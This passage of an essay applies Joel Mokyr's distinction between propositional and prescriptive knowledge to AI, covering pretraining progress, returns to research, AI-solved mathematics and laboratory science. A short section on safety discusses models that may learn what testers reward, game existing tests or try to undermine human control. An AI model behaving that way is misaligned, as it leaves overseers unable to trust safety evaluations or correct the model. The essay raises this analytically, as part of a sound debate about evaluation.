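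The sevenfold figure is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, because the company changed how it divides text into fragments after GPT-4 and its sample is small. According to Techkoll, two broad capability indices also show no matching break in 2026. But Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has since published its own losses, and METR thinks they also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. It seems safe to say that pretraining had not reached its limit, however fast losses were falling.

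### Why it kept improving

One possible explanation is that the epistemic base became wider. Companies may have unpublished knowledge, which would still count as part of Ω. But there is little sign that anyone has discovered why networks generalise. Pachocki describes pretraining as "much simpler and less interpretable" than designing software from scratch. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary account, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems, and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. In that case OpenAI would still have learned something, though mostly about what works.

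A second explanation is that trials are cheap and easy to score, so the stall argument's premise that trials stay costly partly fails. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson, in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), trace this to the late 1980s, when the US government steered AI research towards measurable progress on set tasks. Researchers began to compete on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with an agreed score, so they could agree on which method was better without agreeing on a theory. Koch and Peterson think that this sped up progress but discouraged people from exploring alternatives to ever larger models. Rahimi and Recht had also complained that experiment had come to mean "beating benchmarks".

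Rahimi and Recht observed that engineers adjust their networks until the usual training methods work on them, so a different method that reduces training error faster can give worse results on new data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure what this kind of search has achieved. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering, for example by training a program to predict which text will improve a model's scores, which doesn't require knowing why the text helps. But Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main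 benefit of better model designs was making much larger training runs possible.

Small trials also miss some useful innovations. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some innovations do little in small models, or even harm them, and help only in large ones. Full-size trials would catch these, but they are expensive. Existing knowledge matters most here, because scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer let engineers predict the results of large runs from small ones. Even a fairly narrow base of knowledge can therefore make trial and error much more productive.

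The third explanation is more computing power. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible error, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much computing power, and allowing for irreducible error would raise that number. Raschka says that OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much computing power each model used, so nobody outside the company can separate this effect from better methods. At Anthropic, bigger final training runs may not be the main factor. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

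But computing power also pays for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In this model, doubling only the computing power raises progress by about 37 percent. The exponents are assumptions, but it's hard to dispute that progress depends on computing power, since researchers without computers can't find out which of their ideas work.

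Cheap trials and more computing power together probably explain most of the improvement, with engineers using measured regularities to decide which trials to trust. If so, deep learning doesn't refute Mokyr's argument, because one of the argument's premises doesn't hold here. But deep learning does show that a technique can improve for a long time while its users know little about why it works. Progress could still stall if useful trials become expensive or good data runs out. Patel and Han say they haven't tested whether synthetic data can fill the gap.

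### Safety is harder to check

Trial and error works only when people can recognise an error. Mokyr argues that when people can't easily see whether a technique works, they judge it by how tight its epistemic base is. A model's ability to write code is easy to check, because the code either runs or fails. Its safety, like the effect of a doubtful medicine, is harder to check. A model that behaves well in a test may have good aims or may have learned what testers reward, and the test result alone may not show which. Engineers also can't learn from repeated catastrophes the way they learn from failed training runs.

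Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the existing tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

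A narrow base may therefore be a bigger problem for safety than for performance. Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.70. To choose a sensible limit, companies would need some idea of what those capabilities are, which they can't learn from the loss. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

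## Whether AI adds to propositional knowledge or only to technique

People can learn from an instrument without knowing how it works. Galileo discovered Jupiter's moons in 1610 with a telescope whose optics nobody could yet explain properly. Mokyr mostly talks about AI as an instrument that will help scientists add to propositional knowledge (Ω). Others have used his framework, or ideas close to it, to argue that AI will supply answers without improving people's understanding.

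### Mokyr's view of AI

Mokyr's fullest statement is his Nobel lecture of December 2025, *The Past and Future of Innovation*. Growth from capital, trade and better institutions eventually runs into diminishing returns, and he asks whether growth from technology does too. Pessimists such as the economist Robert Gordon think inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit. Mokyr replies that science builds "taller and taller ladders", that the best fruit may be near the top, and that the tree is still growing. But he adds, in the published text quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, that the picking will become "leaner and leaner" without a better understanding of nature, which is the stall argument applied to a whole economy.

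In the lecture, Mokyr presents AI as the latest in a long line of scientific tools. One of his examples is X-ray crystallography, which scientists use to work out how atoms are arranged in a crystal from the way it scatters X-rays. It has led to more than 20 Nobel prizes and helped reveal the structure of DNA. Mokyr calls AI a "fabulous RA", or research assistant. In an interview two days earlier, Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he compared it to the telescope, the microscope and the vacuum pump. He was more cautious with Aventine, saying that asking him how AI will change the world is like asking Newcomen about the steam engine.

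In November 2026, on Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* podcast, Mokyr said that technological progress is the one thing that "doesn't run into diminishing returns". He added that much innovation recombines existing ideas, and that people can do this only if they know the ideas exist. AI could therefore help just by making existing knowledge easier to access. Even mathematicians lose track of existing solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 entries on a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved", and some of the solutions were years old.

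Mokyr worries more about institutions than about AI. His lecture lists what innovation needs, including rewards for unconventional thinkers, an open market for ideas and freedom of movement. He doubts that institutions will adapt fast enough. He told Marketplace in *Nobel winner Mokyr on innovation, AI and humans messing things up* (2025) that if technology improves and institutions don't, people who are likely to misuse power will get more of it.

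Mokyr also connects AI with narrow epistemic bases in *Is Technology Our Enemy?* (2025), which he wrote in 2023. He says that inventions with such bases are likely to have unexpected side effects, and his examples include leaded petrol and asbestos. He thinks nobody knows enough to estimate what AI's side effects might be, but he does not say there that AI will stop improving.

The comparison with instruments works best when scientists can check what the instrument shows. Other astronomers could build telescopes and look for Jupiter's moons themselves. Similarly, a chemist can use an opaque model's prediction if an experiment can confirm it. The comparison is weaker when the model's answer is the only evidence anyone has.

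### Answers without explanations

Emma Engström, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in Stockholm, uses Mokyr's work to argue that opaque AI is bad for the growth of knowledge. In IFFS's *AI's inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw*, she says that someone who knows scissors work by leverage can design a better pair with longer handles. But when an AI model forecasts the weather better than meteorologists, it has picked up a pattern they have missed, and they can't use that pattern to understand the climate or apply it in another field. If AI replaced meteorologists altogether, she says, people in a hundred years might not understand anything about weather.

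Researchers can sometimes get knowledge out of a model without understanding the model. This is a better reply to Engström than pointing out that nobody understood Jenner's vaccine either. In *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) describe how they trained a model on people's choices between gambles. An algorithm then searched for the simplest choices where the model's predictions contradicted expected utility theory, the standard economic account of such decisions. It rediscovered the Allais paradox, a pair of choices from 1953 in which reasonable people violate the theory. It also found new anomalies, and when the researchers tested these with real incentives, people violated the theory about as often as in the classic cases.

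Another study they describe used a model that predicted from mugshots which defendants judges would release before trial. The researchers showed images generated with the model's help to people, who then came up with new hypotheses, for example that judges respond to whether a defendant looks well-groomed. Anyone can read and test that hypothesis. But finding it took extra work, and a forecaster who only wants to know tomorrow's weather has little reason to do that work.

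The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has a name for the cost of putting it off. Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt*, says that people take on such a debt when they use an answer now and leave the explanation for later. His example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 and whose workings he dates to a 1995 explanation. He sees three dangers:

- **Unusual situations.** People can't easily predict when an unexplained system will fail. Students at MIT altered a photo of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole.
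- **Interactions.** As unexplained drugs or models multiply, the number of combinations to test grows exponentially.
- **Neglect of theory.** Companies may be content with answers and keep their models private, so the academics who would most like to explain them never get the chance.

The last of these matters most for Mokyr's feedback loop, because a technique can't raise new questions for scientists who never see it.

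Aspirin also shows that intellectual debt can be fairly harmless. Chemists found ibuprofen in 1961 by testing one compound after another, ten years before John Vane discovered that aspirin blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain. Zittrain accepts that the debt is often worth taking on, and says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He wants society to keep a "balance sheet" of the unexplained answers it relies on, so researchers can see which ones most need explaining.

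The economics writer Noah Smith is more willing to accept AI methods that work without anyone understanding why. In Noahpinion's *The Third Magic* (2023), he says that people gained power over the world first by recording what they knew and then by finding simple laws of nature, and that AI may be a third way. Languages and economies may follow regularities too complicated for any simple law, but a model with enough data can still use them. He cites a neural network that used satellite images to predict economic growth in areas a kilometre or two across. It accounted for 32–46 percent of the variation in growth over a decade, three to four times as much as the usual method based on night-time lights. Smith thinks the main purpose of knowledge is control, and that understanding is one way to get it. He admits that without simple laws it is harder to foresee when AI will fail.

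Smith republished the essay with comments generated by GPT-5, which include the good objection that predicting what will happen is different from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. The satellite model might use roads to predict growth even if building a new road in a poor district would not cause any. Smith himself points out that understanding lets people carry a principle from one subject to another, as they did when they applied Newton's laws of planetary motion to artillery shells. His view seems most convincing where conditions are stable and mistakes do little harm. In Mokyr's terms, he is describing very productive prescriptive knowledge (λ).

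### Sorting AI's output into Ω and λ

Some of this disagreement disappears once we separate facts from explanations, and knowledge that people hold from knowledge stored only in a model's weights. Knowledge in the weights doesn't count as Ω until somebody extracts it.

**Predicted protein structures** are a clear addition to Ω. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of those molecules. Each prediction can be right or wrong, and biologists can look it up and test it in a laboratory. Engström concedes that this is new knowledge. The predictions don't explain why a chain folds as it does, and researchers have not yet extracted most of whatever AlphaFold's weights encode about that. But a biologist can use a predicted shape to explain something else, such as how a drug attaches to its target.

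An accurate but unexplained weather forecast is also a claim about nature, though it is out of date within days. The lasting gain is the forecasting procedure, which belongs to λ. Meteorologists learn one durable fact from the forecast's success, that today's measurements contain enough information to predict the weather that far ahead, but not which regularities the model used.

DeepMind's 2.2 million predicted crystals, which Mokyr cites in his lecture, are harder to assess, because the number is a poor measure of how much anyone has learned. DeepMind's GNoME system generated the predictions, and the company singled out about 380,000 of the crystals as the most stable. A claim that a crystal is stable can be right or wrong, so it is at least a candidate for Ω. But the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds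 that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known materials, and some contained scarce radioactive elements. A predicted structure also adds nothing to λ until someone works out a recipe for making the crystal.

A computer-checked proof concerns mathematics rather than nature, but Koschnick put mathematics in Ω (propositional knowledge), and mathematical claims, like claims about nature, can be right or wrong. Software such as Lean checks every step, so mathematicians can be extremely confident in the theorem before any of them understands the proof, which makes the knowledge very tight in Mokyr's terms. People can also read the argument, so the explanation isn't contained only in a model.

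Some mathematicians have already learned from such proofs. After OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a trick of his own had turned up in the solutions to two completely different problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all the papers could do new things with them. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further, calling theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its real product. On that view, a proof that nobody reads contributes little beyond adding one fact to Ω.

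Aaronson mentions another possibility, leaving the understanding to AI as well. AI systems might then turn one another's discoveries into useful techniques without any person following the reasoning. λ would grow quickly, but Ω, as Mokyr defines it, might hardly grow.

### Diminishing returns to research

Economists often describe the rising cost of new ideas with an equation like this:

g = αS / A^β

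Here A is the stock of knowledge, g is its growth rate, S is research effort and α is the efficiency of that effort. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. With α fixed, g stays constant only if S grows as fast as A^β, at a rate of βg. If β = 3 and g = 1 percent a year, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year. Knowledge then doubles in about 70 years, by which time effort must be 2³ = 8 times as large.

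*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known estimates. It found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, it estimated that research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s, and that β was about 3. In his lecture, Mokyr shows a similar pattern known as Eroom's law, in which the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halves about every nine years. These findings are compatible with his claim that people never run out of ideas, because each new idea can take more research than the last even if the supply is endless.

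Later work has questioned what the estimates mean. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) argues that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If so, a falling growth rate is normal, but the number of researchers has grown so much that each would still be contributing less. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort and colleagues, followed US firms over 45 years and found that researchers had become *more* productive at patenting. The decline was in growth unrelated to patents. But patents measure λ, so this finding doesn't show whether Ω has become harder to extend.

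AI could speed up growth through any of the three terms:

- **It could raise S**, by doing research or by freeing scientists' time. This need not widen Ω, since all the extra effort could go into trial and error.
- **It could raise α**, by making each unit of effort more productive. A model that picks out promising drugs can do this without explaining anything. A good explanation can do it too, by showing researchers which experiments to skip, and this is closest to what Mokyr means by a ladder.
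- **It could lower β**, so that past discoveries make new ones less difficult. Researchers now have to learn a great deal before they can contribute, and AI could shorten that by finding and summarising what they need. This would lower access costs and leave Ω unchanged. A theory that replaced thousands of separate facts with one principle could also lower β, and it would widen Ω.

Faster growth would therefore not be proof that people understood more.

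A one-time boost to research also raises growth only temporarily. If AI permanently increased research effort by 14 percent while α and β stayed the same, growth would rise from 1 percent to 1.14 percent at first. But the extra knowledge would make further progress harder, and half of the gain in growth would disappear in about 23 years. Growth would eventually return to its old rate, with knowledge about 4.5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (1.14^(1/3) ≈ 1.045). To raise growth permanently, AI would have to keep improving research or make ideas permanently easier to find.

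### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics offers the most striking evidence so far. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in 1992–2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

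Most of OpenAI's 372 results proved or disproved something general, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Only 21 percent were counterexamples, which settle a question but often teach little else. Each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

Laboratory science may not speed up nearly as much. Mullainathan and Rambachan call mathematics a "closed" science because its rules are fixed and the hard part is finding a proof. A computer can then check the proof easily. They contrast this with "patchwork" sciences such as biology, chemistry and medicine, where researchers use many partial theories and have to judge which one applies. A computer can propose a drug in minutes, but researchers still have to test it in cells, animals and patients to find out whether it works.

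The best survey evidence fits this contrast. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, asked 637 scientists in the US and UK about their use of AI. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time into more research. For someone who works 50 hours a week, this is the 14 percent increase in effort from the example above. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and they don't measure knowledge gained. Still, if the backlog is growing, scientists are adding hypotheses faster than they can test them, and an untested hypothesis adds little to Ω.

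Testing can limit how much AI speeds up research. If half the time in a project goes into thinking, reading and analysis, and AI makes all of that ten times faster, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before. Even if that half took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, so much of AI's current help is with tasks outside the laboratory. AI could ease the bottleneck by helping scientists choose better experiments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests that agents choose which ideas to pursue by their plausibility, their cost and how much uncertainty a result would remove. That would raise α even if laboratories worked no faster.

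AI may also be drawing scientists towards subjects they already know well. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent. The difference in output may partly reflect who chooses to use AI. The narrowing is small but a bad sign for Ω if it continues, because new fields tend to start where data are scarce.

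cpwalker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, applies Mokyr's framework to this problem and worries most about the flow of knowledge from practice back to theory. In 2020, Toyota engineers found that their experimental batteries were failing in a way that no existing model predicted, because pores were forming at an internal boundary and causing cracks. Researchers at Vanderbilt University used this to revise the theory, which in turn gave the engineers better design rules. If an AI tool had designed the battery, cpwalker argues, the engineers might have found it harder to tell a real anomaly from a mistake by the model. Companies also rarely publish their failures.

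AI could make people less open even in mathematics. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now be enough to set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science.
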